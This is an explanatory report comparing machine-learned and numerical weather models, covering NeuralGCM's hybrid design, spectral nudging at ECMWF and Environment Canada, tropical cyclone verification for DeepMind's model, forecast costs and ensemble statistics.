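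Developers can also give rare events more weight in training, but this can't help with events that aren't in the data, and it can go wrong even for events that are. *TailWeather* (2026) describes a small correction to FourCastNet's forecasts, trained with more weight on extreme conditions. The correction reduced the RMSE of seven-day wind forecasts by 30 to 55 percent but made the forecasts worse at detecting extremes at every lead time. In *Target Concept Tuning Improves Extreme Weather Forecasting*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead adapt a model only for the situations in which it fails, such as typhoons, to preserve its skill in ordinary weather. More detailed data can also help. Google improved its forecasts of cyclone strength by adding a dedicated cyclone database to training, as described in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*.

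Adding physical laws to the training may help less than expected. In the cyclone experiment, FourCastNet's winds near the storm center didn't match its pressures as physics requires, whether or not it had trained on strong cyclones. So its failure on the strongest storms came mainly from the lack of strong cyclones in its training data.

The remaining option is to generate the missing examples. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, until a weather model turned it west like Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The altered storm's central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes a network trained without the 96 most extreme storms in its record, including Hurricane Harvey. The network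 still generated storms beyond the limit used to exclude those 96, although that limit applied to combinations of duration and intensity. Generating a plausible extreme storm is also easier than forecasting when a real one will strike.

Numerical models can simulate many examples of weather with no precedent in the record, including weather from climates warmer than today's. Zhang and colleagues recommend training data-driven models on these simulations. Messori and colleagues do too, but say the approach remains largely untested for record-breaking weather.

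## Can a physical model be rebuilt so that it learns?

Modelers have tried to combine the physical equations that help numerical models in unprecedented weather with the learned models' ability to improve with data. Some replace the parameterizations with a neural network and train it inside the physical model. Others keep an existing model and either add a learned correction or steer it toward a learned model's forecast while it runs.

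### A network inside the equations

NeuralGCM is the most thorough rebuild. It keeps *D*, the physics that the grid can resolve, and replaces the cloud and turbulence formulas *P* with a neural network:

rate of change of *x* = *D*(*x*) + *NN*(*x*; *θ*)

A forecast has four stages:

1. An encoder converts ERA5 data into the model's own variables. It includes a learned correction that prevents the false waves a sudden start would otherwise set off.
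2. The physical part, called the dynamical core, calculates how the large-scale wind, temperature, pressure and moisture are changing.
3. For each column of air, the network estimates the combined effect of clouds, radiation, rain and turbulence. Its inputs are the conditions in that column and how they vary nearby, the sunlight, the sea temperature and the sea ice. The network takes about 1.5 times as much computing as one step of the core, so the model usually reuses its output for 30 minutes of simulated time.
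4. The model adds the two rates of change and repeats stages 2 and 3 until the end of the forecast, when a decoder converts the result back.

Earlier modelers trained neural networks separately and then inserted them into physical models. Such a network can push the model into conditions that were not in its training data, where the network's errors grow and the simulation may drift or break down. NeuralGCM avoids this by training the network on whole forecasts, with the physics running.

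That requires a differentiable model, meaning one in which the computer can calculate how much any number inside the model affects the final forecast. For example, suppose a town is 4 degrees warmer than normal. In each six-hour step, the physics keeps 90 percent of the departure and the learned part adds *θ* degrees. After three steps, the departure is

0.729 × 4 + (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) × *θ* = 2.92 + 2.71*θ*

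If *θ* is 0.5, the forecast is 4.27 degrees above normal. If the real value is 3, the error is 1.27. A differentiable program works backward through the three steps and calculates that the forecast rises by 2.71 degrees for each unit of *θ*, so the gradient of the squared error is 2 × 1.27 × 2.71 ≈ 6.9. Subtracting 0.05 times this gradient from *θ* lowers it to about 0.16, and the forecast becomes 3.34.

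With an ordinary program, the modeler would have to rerun the forecast once for each parameter in *θ*, changing that parameter slightly to see its effect. This is practical for five constants, but a network with a million weights would need a million extra forecasts for every update. NeuralGCM therefore uses a new dynamical core written in JAX, a library that calculates gradients automatically.

Training started with six-hour forecasts and gradually extended to as much as five days, because the untrained model was too inaccurate for longer ones. The loss for single forecasts has three parts. The first is the squared error, which gradually stops counting small features at longer lead times because their positions become unpredictable. The second penalizes forecasts that are too smooth or too rough, and the third penalizes errors that persist on average. The ensemble version trains on CRPS,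 as ECMWF's learned ensemble does.

### How well NeuralGCM works

*Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* tests NeuralGCM on 732 forecasts from 2020, a year none of the learned models had trained on. In the first one to three days, NeuralGCM and GraphCast had the smallest errors, with small differences between variables. NeuralGCM's grid points for this test were 0.7 degrees apart, about 78 kilometers at the equator, while GraphCast's were about 28 kilometers apart. The ensemble version of NeuralGCM, on a grid twice as coarse, had lower errors than ECMWF's numerical ensemble for almost all variables and lead times up to 15 days. But the scoring used a 1.5-degree grid, which hides local detail, and ECMWF's ensemble had not yet moved to its 9-kilometer grid.

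NeuralGCM's single forecasts were sharper than GraphCast's, though blurrier than those of HRES. They stayed about as sharp throughout the forecast, while GraphCast's became blurrier. NeuralGCM underestimated extremes of rain minus evaporation in the tropics, and it can't separate the two because its network predicts only their combined effect.

When both models were trained on data through 2017, GraphCast's errors tended to grow from 2018 to 2022, while NeuralGCM's showed no clear trend. This may be partly because NeuralGCM's physical equations still hold in later years. But NeuralGCM also receives sea temperatures and sea ice as inputs, which GraphCast does not, so the physics may not explain the whole difference.

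The final version, published in *Nature* in 2024, reports computing savings of "orders of magnitude" over conventional models. Much of the saving probably comes from the coarser grid. By the cube rule, a 9-kilometer model needs about 650 times as much computing as a 78-kilometer one, before counting NeuralGCM's fewer levels. Conventional models are much less accurate on such coarse grids, so training probably helps mainly by making a coarse grid accurate enough.

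Google later trained a version on satellite measurements of rain as well as ERA5. *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations* (2024) reports that this version forecast rain substantially better than ECMWF's ensemble, despite its coarse grid. It was also better than ERA5 at reproducing average rainfall, extremes and the time of day when rain falls. The advantage might be smaller when measured against rain gauges, as it was for WeatherNext 3.

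*Impacts of tropical forecast errors on two extreme precipitation events* (Li, Dias and colleagues, 2026) independently tested NeuralGCM against an experimental version of the US numerical model. The models forecast the large-scale weather pattern behind two very wet spells in western North America, three to four weeks ahead. NeuralGCM did better than the numerical model, but so did Pangu-Weather, which contains no physical equations. When Li and colleagues kept the tropics in the models close to what really happened, all three improved, the numerical model most. This suggests that errors in the tropics caused much of the numerical model's disadvantage, although two cases can't show how common this is.

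### A correction for an existing model

ECMWF has also used networks to correct the IFS without replacing its formulas:

rate of change of *x* = *D*(*x*) + *P*(*x*; *c*) + *NN*(*x*; *θ*)

Here the network only has to learn the error that the formulas leave. It trains on the increments from data assimilation. In the example of the faulty cooling formula, each short forecast is 1.25 degrees too cold and each analysis is 0.25 degrees too cold, so the increment is always +1 degree, the size of the fault. A network that adds 1 degree every six hours removes the fault.

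Unlike model output statistics, a correction inside the model also improves the next step, the winds that depend on temperature, and the short forecast used in the next analysis. But real increments are noisy, and some come from errors in the observations rather than in the model, so the network may learn those errors.

ECMWF's *Machine learning for numerical weather prediction* traces the centre's work on learned corrections during data assimilation to a 2020 study by Massimo Bonavita and Patrick Laloyaux. ERA6 will use the method, so future learned models will train on data produced partly with a learned correction to a numerical model.

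ECMWF's decision to use the correction suggests that it helps, but not by how much. The closest measured gain comes from Arduini and colleagues, who tuned land-surface constants with the same kind of increments and improved five-day temperature forecasts by 4 to 10 percent. A network could gain more, because it can correct kinds of error that a few constants can't, but this isn't guaranteed. In earlier work outside ECMWF, learned corrections reduced some errors of very coarse models, but those models remained much less accurate than the best ones.

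### Steering with a learned forecast

The simplest way to combine the two kinds of model is spectral nudging. ECMWF starts AIFS and the IFS from the same analysis and runs AIFS first. While the IFS runs, an extra term pulls its large-scale temperature and the rotation of its winds toward the AIFS forecast:

extra rate of change = −(IFS value − AIFS value) / 12 hours

The IFS takes a step every 7.5 minutes, so each step removes about 1 percent of the difference between its forecast and the AIFS forecast. If the IFS is 3 degrees warmer over a wide region, the pull alone would reduce the gap to 1.1 degrees in 12 hours. The IFS's own physics acts at the same time, so the two forecasts never match completely. ECMWF applies the pull only to patterns more than about 2,000 kilometers across and only in the lower atmosphere, because learned models are weaker in the stratosphere.

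Smaller patterns have to stay free because AIFS Single and GraphCast smooth them. Suppose that, at some scale, a forecast pattern has Γ times the strength of the real one and a correlation of ρ with it. Separovic, Husain and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Global Weather Prediction at ECCC Using Spectral-Nudging-Based Hybrid NWP-MLWP Modelling*, show that the squared error at that scale is proportional to

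(1 − Γ)² + 2Γ(1 − ρ)

The mean squared error is smallest when Γ, the ratio of forecast to observed amplitude, equals ρ, the correlation between forecast and observations. If the correlation is 0.3, the forecast with the smallest error shows the pattern at only 30 percent of its real strength. Steering the IFS toward such a forecast would weaken its storms.

Canada developed the method for daily forecasting. *Leveraging data-driven weather models for improving numerical weather prediction skill* (Husain, Separovic and colleagues, 2024) reports 122 forecasts from the winter and summer of 2022 in which Canada's numerical model, GEM, was steered toward GraphCast. At ECMWF, Polichtchouk and colleagues tested single forecasts. *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (Polichtchouk, Lang and colleagues, 2026) extends the method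 to ensembles of 50 members and 207 starting dates. The table compares each steered model with the same model running without steering.

| | GEM, single forecast | IFS, single forecast | IFS, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale weather outside the tropics | 3–13 hours gained at day 7 | 12–18 hours gained | About half a day gained |
| Large-scale weather in the tropics | 26 hours or more gained | Up to 1.5 days gained | Up to 2 days gained |
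| Wind and temperature at weather stations | Slightly better | About 3–5 percent better | About 1–3 percent better |
| Rain | Better in North America in winter, unchanged in summer | Heavy rain up to 5 percent better over hills and mountains in summer, slightly worse in winter | Up to about 3 percent better |
| Tropical cyclone tracks | Better | Up to 50 km closer, or about 12 hours gained | 12–24 hours gained |
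| Tropical cyclone strength | About the same | About the same | About the same |
| Extra computing | 25 percent | 13 percent | 9 percent |

Numerical models have historically gained about a day per decade, so a gain of 12 to 18 hours is large. ECMWF's steered single forecasts also failed less often. Polichtchouk and colleagues counted six-day forecasts whose 500 hPa height pattern had an anomaly correlation below 40 percent. The total across Europe, North America and East Asia fell from 32 to 17.

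Large-scale winds carry a cyclone along, so a better large-scale forecast improves the forecast of its track. Its strength depends on processes near the center, which steering leaves to the numerical model. In the ensemble test, the IFS underestimated cyclone winds by 10 to 15 knots with or without steering, while AIFS underestimated them by 23 to 30 knots.

GEM steered by GraphCast can occasionally predict something that neither model predicts alone. Five and a half days before Storm Eunice hit northwestern Europe in February 2022, GEM and GraphCast both missed it, but the steered GEM predicted it. Husain and colleagues think that GraphCast had suitable large-scale conditions but smoothed the storm away. In forecasts starting a day and a half later, all three predicted the storm.

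In most respects, though, the steered model's extra skill comes from the learned one. AIFS Single was still about a day ahead of the steered IFS in the tropics. It was also better at forecasting rain and temperature near the ground, while the steered IFS was better at forecasting near-surface wind up to day five.

Environment and Climate Change Canada (2026), the national weather agency, put its steered system into regular service in May 2026, after more than a year of tests. The system uses a Canadian adaptation of GraphCast that the agency trained partly on its own analyses. According to Separovic and colleagues, the steering adds little in the first three days, mainly because forecasts for those days depend on smaller patterns that it leaves out.

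The team has tried to fix this by changing the loss so that weakening a pattern no longer reduces the error. This allowed steering at smaller scales, and errors two to five days ahead were 5 to 15 percent smaller than with the physics-only system. But beyond day three in winter and day six in summer, errors were up to 10 percent larger than with ordinary steering. Canada plans to steer its finer regional models in 2027 and its ensemble in 2028.

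### What makes rebuilding hard

Old code is one obstacle. The US atmospheric model FV3 has 376,578 lines of code, compared with 5,417 for GraphCast, and rewriting it to make it differentiable would be a huge job. Some of its formulas would also need to change. If a formula starts rain only when humidity passes a threshold, a tiny change in humidity usually has no effect on the rain, so the gradient is zero and can't guide training.

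The IFS already has part of what a model needs in order to learn. ECMWF's data assimilation uses a program called an adjoint to trace mismatches with observations back to the starting state. Training a neural network works in much the same way, but it changes the weights instead of the starting state. ECMWF has also trained networks to imitate some of the IFS's formulas, and it can derive adjoint code from these networks instead of writing it by hand.

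Some versions of NeuralGCM also become unstable in long simulations, although training the networks together with the physics helps. To get the stable rainfall version, the developers trained several copies from different random starting weights and kept the most stable one. Li and colleagues describe the 1.4-degree version as stable for up to about two years, which is ample for a weather forecast but short for climate work.

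Training through a long forecast also takes a lot of computing and memory. With one network calculation per half hour, a five-day forecast requires 240 calculations, and the computer has to store or recalculate the states between them to work out the gradients. Even GraphCast's 12-step chains strained the memory of its chips. Training NeuralGCM at 9 kilometers would multiply the computing per example by about 650, so the model will probably remain much coarser than the IFS for some time.

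Training also adjusts the network to offset the dynamical core's errors on a particular grid, so a better core or a finer grid could make forecasts worse until developers retrain the network. Steering avoids much of this problem because it doesn't need retuning when the numerical model's grid changes, and it may even make the numerical model easier to improve.

Polichtchouk and colleagues tested this by doubling the rate at which thunderclouds in the IFS draw in surrounding air. The change made groups of storms more realistic but worsened the large-scale forecast. Steering roughly halved the harm to upper-level wind and temperature and preserved the improvement in the storms, but the harm to humidity near the ground stayed about the same. Developers could therefore adopt some realistic changes that they would otherwise reject, but they still need to test without steering because it can hide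 new faults.

ECMWF reruns forecasts for past years to establish what is normal. AIFS was trained on many of those years, so steered forecasts for them would look too good. Steering may also require retraining when the IFS is upgraded, as AIFS itself does.

### Where the limit lies

NeuralGCM solves the equations of motion and also learns directly from decades of weather data. The word "cannot" in the 2023 revision of *GraphCast* is therefore too strong for physical models in general, but the narrower wording in *Science* still fairly describes conventional models such as the IFS.

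Traditional models learn little from data because their uncertain formulas have a fixed form and their code makes training impractical. Solving only one of these problems would help less than solving both. *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations* suggests connecting the differentiable core to traditional formulas and training their constants. That would make tuning much faster, but the formulas would keep their structural error. If developers instead add a flexible network to code that isn't differentiable, they have to train it separately from the physics, and it may not work well once the two are combined.

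Steering avoids both problems but doesn't solve them. The numerical model's equations don't change, but its forecasts improve when developers retrain the learned model on newer weather. Separovic and colleagues point out that a new learned model is easy to swap in, so weather centers may begin to update that part more often. The combined system can then improve with new data between upgrades of the numerical model, though not by much more than the learned model does.

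## Which kind of model forecasts better today?

Learned models now have smaller average errors than numerical models in most global forecasts several days ahead, and they forecast the paths of tropical cyclones better. Numerical models still often do better on record-breaking weather and show more local detail. The size of each gap depends partly on how researchers score the forecasts.

### The same truth and the same information

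GraphCast's best-known test compared it with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution numerical forecast, on the weather of 2018. GraphCast starts from ERA5 and learned to predict it, while HRES starts from ECMWF's daily analyses, so scoring both against ERA5 would have given HRES an error before its first step. Lam and colleagues report in *GraphCast* that they therefore scored GraphCast against ERA5 and HRES against the starting states of later HRES forecasts, so that both models began with zero error.

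This method doesn't detect errors that a forecast shares with its own analysis. Scoring against weather stations avoids this problem, but stations are scarce over the oceans, and the correct average for a 28-kilometer grid cell can differ from the reading at a station inside it.

For a fair comparison, the models also need equally recent information. ERA5's noon analysis uses observations made up to 21:00, while HRES's uses observations only up to 15:00. A forecast started from ERA5's noon analysis would therefore draw on six extra hours of observations from the period it was supposed to predict. At 06:00 and 18:00, both systems use observations from up to three hours later, so the team started GraphCast's test forecasts only at those times. HRES forecasts from those hours stop after 3.75 days, so for longer lead times the team had to use the HRES forecasts from midnight and noon.

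GraphCast had a smaller RMSE than HRES on 90.3 percent of 1,380 targets (69 combinations of variable and level, each at 20 lead times). Without the 50 hPa level, the highest tested, GraphCast was significantly better on 96.9 percent of the targets. The GraphCast team left out rain because ERA5's rainfall data has known biases.

### Blurring and the double penalty

A useful forecast can have a worse RMSE than a useless one. Suppose a small storm drops 10 millimeters of rain on one of ten towns and leaves the other nine dry.

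| Forecast | Squared errors | RMSE over the ten towns |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm, but in the next town | 100 and 100 | 4.5 mm |
| No rain anywhere | 100 | 3.2 mm |
| 5 mm in the right town and 5 mm in the next | 25 and 25 | 2.2 mm |

A forecast that puts the right storm in slightly the wrong place loses points twice, once for missing the rain where it fell and once for predicting rain where none fell. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. A forecast with no storm loses points only once. A blurred forecast of 5 millimeters scores best of the three, even though no town got that amount.

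HRES incurs the double penalty whenever it misplaces a storm, while GraphCast learned in training to blur its forecasts. To test whether this explained GraphCast's lead, Lam and colleagues fitted a blurring filter to each model to minimize its RMSE. GraphCast still beat HRES on 88.0 percent of the targets, so blurring accounted for only about 30 of its roughly 1,250 wins. We can't tell from this count how much the margins shrank.

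Blurring still makes a forecast less useful. ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* notes that smoothing generally improves AIFS's global scores but makes it underestimate extremes. ECMWF has begun to accept slightly worse scores to get sharper forecasts. Chantry and colleagues report that AIFS Single version 2 smooths less than version 1.1 and has a slightly larger RMSE, but they consider it more useful. Training ensembles on CRPS encourages blurring less, because CRPS rewards a realistic range of outcomes.

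Weather services correct forecasts statistically before publishing them, so a learned model's lead over a numerical one should be measured after both have been corrected the same way. *Statistical post-processing yields accurate probabilistic forecasts from Artificial Intelligence weather models* (2025) describes how Australia's Bureau of Meteorology ran AIFS forecasts through its existing correction system without changing any settings. The corrections improved AIFS about as much as they improved ECMWF's numerical forecasts, so learned models evidently have systematic errors too.

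### Global forecasts up to two weeks ahead

ECMWF runs both kinds of model and compares their forecasts. Haiden and Chevallier report that in 2025 its data-driven models, AIFS Single and the AIFS ensemble, beat their numerical IFS counterparts on most measures, near the ground and higher up. Their errors in medium-range forecasts were typically 5 to 15 percent smaller. Their rain forecasts were about 10 percent better, a gain equal to half a day to a day of lead time, or five to ten years of improvement in numerical models at the historical pace.

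AIFS was especially good in calm winter weather, when cold air settles near the ground and numerical models often make large temperature errors. ECMWF's advisory committee also noted that learned forecasts are less "jumpy", meaning they change less from one run to the next. AIFS was about as good as several other learned models, and all of them lost a little skill over the previous 12 months. The committee gave no cause, but weather that was harder to predict or the growing age of the training data could explain the loss.

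Those figures compare the first versions of AIFS with the IFS before its May 2026 upgrade. The new AIFS also forecasts waves and snow cover, and according to ECMWF (2026), AIFS Single beats the upgraded IFS on both.

In December 2025, the US weather agency, NOAA, also began running AIGFS, a learned model based on GraphCast, beside its numerical model, GFS. NOAA reported that AIGFS had smaller errors than GFS for large-scale weather but larger errors for the strength of tropical cyclones. It also launched a learned ensemble, which gave 18 to 24 hours more lead time than the numerical one, and a hybrid ensemble, which pools the members of both and did better than either alone.

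Google's WeatherNext 3 has the largest reported lead over a numerical ensemble near the ground, up to 40 percent for temperature at airport stations, but Google ran that comparison itself.

### Tropical cyclones

A cyclone forecast mainly predicts the storm's path, or track, and its strongest wind, or intensity. Learned models made rapid progress on tracks, since these follow the large-scale winds. But the winds they forecast were much too weak, because intensity depends on the storm's core, which is too small for a 28-kilometer grid to capture.

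Storm track forecasts have continued to improve. Alet and colleagues found that the method behind WeatherNext 2 predicted tracks three days ahead as accurately as GenCast, Google's earlier ensemble model, did two days ahead. Some of that gain came from the new method's shorter time step, which makes it easier to follow a storm from one forecast map to the next. But a version with GenCast's 12-hour step was still more accurate than GenCast for forecasts two or more days ahead.

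In August 2026, Google DeepMind published WeatherNext Cyclones in *Nature*, a model that forecasts both the track and the intensity of cyclones. The team trained it on nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and a database of nearly 5,000 past storms (Google DeepMind, *WeatherNext*, 2026). On storms from 2023 and 2024, it gained more than a day of lead time over other leading models in forecasting track, intensity and the extent of strong winds. Its three-day forecasts had an average error of about 100 kilometers in position and 11 knots in wind speed. According to DeepMind, the gain in lead time equals a decade of progress at the pace of the past 20 years.

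The model works on a 28-kilometer grid, although forecasters had long thought that good intensity forecasts needed much finer grids. DeepMind calls the reason for the model's accuracy an open question. The storm database probably helps, because the network can learn from it how strong a storm's winds usually are in given surroundings without representing the storm's core on its grid. Model output statistics (MOS) similarly correct for local features that a grid leaves out.

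Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) began using learned models in 2025 and scored them after the season. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the average of DeepMind's ensemble with the center's official forecasts and with other models, including consensus forecasts, which combine several models.

| 2025 season | Atlantic | Eastern North Pacific |
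|---|---|---|
| Track | DeepMind slightly better than the NHC up to 3 days ahead | DeepMind better than the NHC and every consensus 2 to 5 days ahead |
| Intensity | NHC better than every model at 12 hours and 4 days, about level with DeepMind otherwise | DeepMind the best single model up to 2 days ahead, regional numerical models better after that |
| ECMWF's numerical model | Average for track up to 3 days, then close to DeepMind; little or no skill for intensity | Good for track from 2.5 days; worst of all for intensity |

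The forecasters could see DeepMind's forecasts when they wrote the official ones, so the official forecasts are not an independent benchmark. The forecasters would probably have trailed the model by more if they hadn't seen its forecasts. The comparison also leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the Pacific, because DeepMind's forecasts were missing for them.

Early press reports made the model's lead look larger. heise online's *AI beats meteorologists* gives average five-day track errors of 165 nautical miles (about 305 kilometers) for DeepMind and 360 (about 665 kilometers) for GFS, and describes the model as ahead of the human forecasters. The NHC's own figures also show that GFS did badly, but they show DeepMind ahead of the official Atlantic forecasts only for the first three days.

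The lead grew in 2026. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that through 6 September DeepMind's track errors were up to 30 percent smaller than the NHC's at five days, over the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific combined. Its intensity forecasts were only about as accurate as the NHC's, and a consensus that corrects each model's recent biases did best. DeepMind's forecasts also changed more from run to run than the official ones as Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii. The NHC deliberately changes its forecasts gradually, accepting slightly larger errors, because officials can't reverse an evacuation every six hours.

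In October, Hurricane Isaias struck near Destin, Florida. Conventional models first forecast a track toward southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model forecast one toward the western Florida Panhandle from the beginning, according to Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*. A single storm is weak evidence, and not all learned models did as well. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, sorts hurricane models into three groups.

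The largest independent test comes from a University at Albany team led by Brian Tang, which checked WeatherNext Cyclones on 385 storms around the world from June 2022 to May 2026 and published the results in *Geophysical Research Letters*. According to 商傳媒's *實測 Google 颶風 AI 模型 美大學研究證實預測力超越官方* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, the model beat NOAA's hurricane models at every lead time from one to five days and was about as accurate as human forecasters beyond the first day. For rapid intensification, in which a storm's winds rise by at least 35 miles an hour within a day, it was as reliable as the main existing tools and gave fewer false alarms. But it underestimated storms' peak strength, its accuracy varied between oceans, and its range of forecasts was too narrow. The narrow range is a serious fault because emergency planners need to know about the worst plausible case.

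Other tests have also found that data-driven models forecast peak winds that are too weak. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested the method behind WeatherNext 2 on storms of 2025. For about 90 percent of the 41 storms scored, the method gave the storm's actual track a higher probability than ECMWF's numerical ensemble did. But its peak winds were too weak, by about as much as GenCast's at short and medium lead times.

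A simple correction can remove most of this bias. In *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) corrected AIFS forecasts whose strongest winds were almost 29 knots too weak on average. They trained a second model on storms from 2016 to 2024 to predict AIFS's error from its forecast of the storm and the surrounding air. On storms from 2025, the bias fell to about 2 knots, and the average error was about 11 knots, statistically no different from that of Google's cyclone model. During rapid intensification, the error fell from about 70 knots to 23, though forecasts of the strongest storms were often still too weak.

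The correction applies the old idea of MOS to a learned model. It also shows that AIFS's forecasts contained most of the information needed to estimate a storm's strength, even though the forecast winds were far too weak. The correction is still a prototype and works only with single forecasts.

Learned models may also help forecasters predict storm formation. A study led by Sharan Majumdar examined how well the IFS and AIFS forecast the formation of Atlantic cyclones (University of Miami, 2026). AIFS gave useful guidance several days ahead, and the researchers recommend using it alongside the numerical model.

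### Three to six weeks ahead

At longer ranges the two kinds of model forecast about equally well. ECMWF's AIFS-SUBS, which began running experimentally in real time in December 2026, forecasts up to six weeks ahead on a grid of about one degree. It moves forward in steps of one day instead of six hours, so its errors have fewer steps in which to build up. According to the paper *AIFS-SUBS*, the model's probabilities are as good as those of the IFS ensemble from week two to week six, and its systematic biases are much smaller.

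AIFS-SUBS has its clearest advantage in forecasting the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a large area of tropical rain and cloud that moves eastward around the globe over one to two months and influences weather elsewhere. Its forecasts of the oscillation's clouds remain skillful about eight days further ahead than those of the IFS, in which the pattern tends to fade too quickly.

Testing such a model takes several years of weather data, because the events that make these forecasts possible occur only a few times a year. ECMWF kept 2007 to 2011 out of the training data for testing. Those years fall in the middle of the training record, so testing on them gives little evidence of how the model will cope with a changing climate. Matching the IFS is also a modest achievement at this range, because even the best forecasts in Guan and colleagues' tests were only slightly better than the historical odds.

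### Rain and local detail

AIFS forecasts rain several days ahead better than the IFS on average. But forecasting a cloudburst in one valley tomorrow depends on hills, coastlines and single storms that AIFS can't represent, because its grid points are about 28 kilometers apart. Consistent with this, ECMWF's advisory committee noted in its 2025 assessment that AIFS's lead in wind forecasts was larger over flat land than over complex terrain.

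ECMWF's 4.4-kilometer runs still scored higher than its 9-kilometer forecasts, and the committee noted that the 2024 IFS upgrade had helped the finer model more. But this compares two numerical models, so it doesn't show that either forecasts better than AIFS.

An overall score can hide better forecasts of heavy rain. After the latest IFS upgrade, ECMWF's ensemble scored slightly worse on rain overall because it now forecasts light rain more often. But according to an ECMWF presentation, its forecasts of more than 10 millimeters of rain in a day improved, as did its forecasts of cyclone pressure and wind speed. Someone who needs flood warnings would therefore prefer the new version.

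Numerical models' advantage in detail is likely to shrink as other learned models move to finer grids and train on more observations, as WeatherNext 3 did.

### What a forecast costs

Learned models are far cheaper to run. The operators and developers give these figures:

| Model | Forecast | Time and computing |
|---|---|---|
| HRES, numerical | 10 days, 9 km grid | About an hour on a supercomputer |
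| GraphCast | 10 days, 28 km grid | Under a minute on one of Google's TPU chips |
| WeatherNext Cyclones | 15 days, 28 km grid | Under a minute on one TPU |
| GenCast | 15 days, 28 km grid | About 8 minutes on one TPU |
| AIFS | 10 days, about 28 km grid | About 2.5 minutes on one GPU, from ECMWF's figure of 30 hours for a year of tests |
| AIGFS | 16 days, 28 km grid | About 40 minutes, with 0.3 percent of the computing that GFS uses |

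The comparison with HRES slightly exaggerates the gap in computing because HRES has a finer grid. By the cube rule, a 28-kilometer numerical forecast takes about a thirtieth as much computing as a 9-kilometer one. It would still take a few minutes on a supercomputer, while a data-driven forecast takes about a minute on one chip.

The figures also exclude the computing needed to make the analysis and train the model. Training GraphCast took about 900 chip-days, as much computing as 1.3 million forecasts that take one minute each. A service that made 1,000 forecasts four times a day would reach that number in less than a year, so for a heavily used model, training soon becomes a minor part of the total computing.

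Data-driven forecasts take little computing time, so forecasters can run much larger ensembles. DeepMind ran 50 forecasts at a time for each cyclone in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026. If a storm has a 1 percent chance of intensifying rapidly, an ensemble of 50 has about a 60 percent chance of containing no forecast that shows it (0.99^50 ≈ 0.6), while an ensemble of 1,000 will contain about ten. This assumes that each forecast has a realistic chance of being extreme. The Albany team found that the forecasts covered a narrow range, so the extra members probably show the worst cases less often than they should.

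Speed also matters to the NHC, which has to issue each official forecast three hours after its nominal starting time. The noon run of GFS arrives about an hour too late for the 15:00 forecast, so forecasters use the previous run, shifted to match the storm's current position. A learned model also has to wait for the analysis, but it can then finish within minutes.

### Why weather services run both

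ECMWF, the US and Canadian weather services and the NHC all use numerical and learned models side by side. ECMWF's stated aim is to combine the strengths of both kinds rather than replace physical modeling (*Newsletter No 187*, 2026). AIFS needs the IFS's analyses, and numerical models are a safeguard in unprecedented weather.

Combining models also reduces error directly. If two forecasts have errors of the same typical size and the correlation between those errors is *r*, then

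squared error of their average = squared error of one forecast × (1 + *r*) / 2

Two versions of the same numerical model tend to make similar errors. If the correlation *r* between their errors is 0.9, averaging their forecasts lowers the RMSE by only about 2.5 percent. A numerical and a learned model are built differently, so their errors are probably less alike. If *r* is 0.5, averaging lowers the RMSE by about 13 percent. This helps explain why NOAA's hybrid ensemble beat both the learned and the numerical ensembles it combines.

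Combining two models helps less if one is much worse than the other, and a simple average can then be worse than the better model alone. The NHC's most successful consensus forecast handles this by weighting models according to their past performance and correcting their biases. In the 2025 season, it was the best of the main consensus forecasts for Atlantic tracks at every lead time.

Forecasters also need time to learn when to trust a new model. In a National Weather Service interview, Wallace Hogsett, the National Hurricane Center's science and operations officer, describes testing the learned models with outside partners before anyone used them for decisions. During the 2025 hurricane season, forecasters began using them as guidance alongside the older models. Forecasts from some of the new models didn't always arrive in time for routine use, which is another reason to keep running the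 older ones.

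## Does a system that learns always overtake a mature one?

Learned weather models overtook numerical ones on most average scores within a few years. As Subramanian and colleagues recount, FourCastNet came close to the accuracy of numerical forecasts, and its successors exceeded that accuracy. This seems to fit a general pattern in which a mature system starts ahead but improves slowly, because experts have already fixed its easier faults, while a learning system starts behind and improves faster. The learning system will eventually overtake the mature one if both keep improving at the same rates as before, but often one of those rates changes.

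### When the curves cross

Suppose a mature system has an error of 100, which falls by 2 percent a year, and a newcomer has an error of 130, which falls by 10 percent a year. After *t* years, the errors are 100 × 0.98^*t* and 130 × 0.90^*t*. They are equal when

*t* = ln(130/100) / ln(0.98/0.90) ≈ 3.1 years

Even with an initial error of 200, the learning system would catch up with the mature one in about eight years. Limits on its improvement matter much more than its initial error.

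| What limits the newcomer | What happens |
|---|---|
| Nothing | It takes the lead after 3.1 years and keeps it |
| Its error can't fall below 50 | It takes the lead after 7.7 years and loses it after about 32 |
| Its error can't fall below 60 | It gets within 1 percent after about 15 years but never takes the lead |
| Its data run out after two years, and its yearly gain drops to 3 percent | It takes the lead after 11 years |
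| Its data run out after four years, and it stops improving | It takes the lead after 3.1 years and loses it after 7.9 |

In the rows with a floor, the part of the error above the floor shrinks by 10 percent a year. The mature system can regain the lead in this example because its error has no floor. In weather forecasting, chaos sets a floor for both kinds of model.

The mature system's improvement of 2 percent a year is realistic for a numerical weather model. In Subich's tests, the error of Canada's numerical model was about 37 meters at five days and 88 at ten, and interpolating gives about 47 at six days. Numerical forecasts have historically gained one day of lead time per decade. At that pace, the six-day error would fall from 47 to 37 meters in ten years, or by about 2.4 percent a year.

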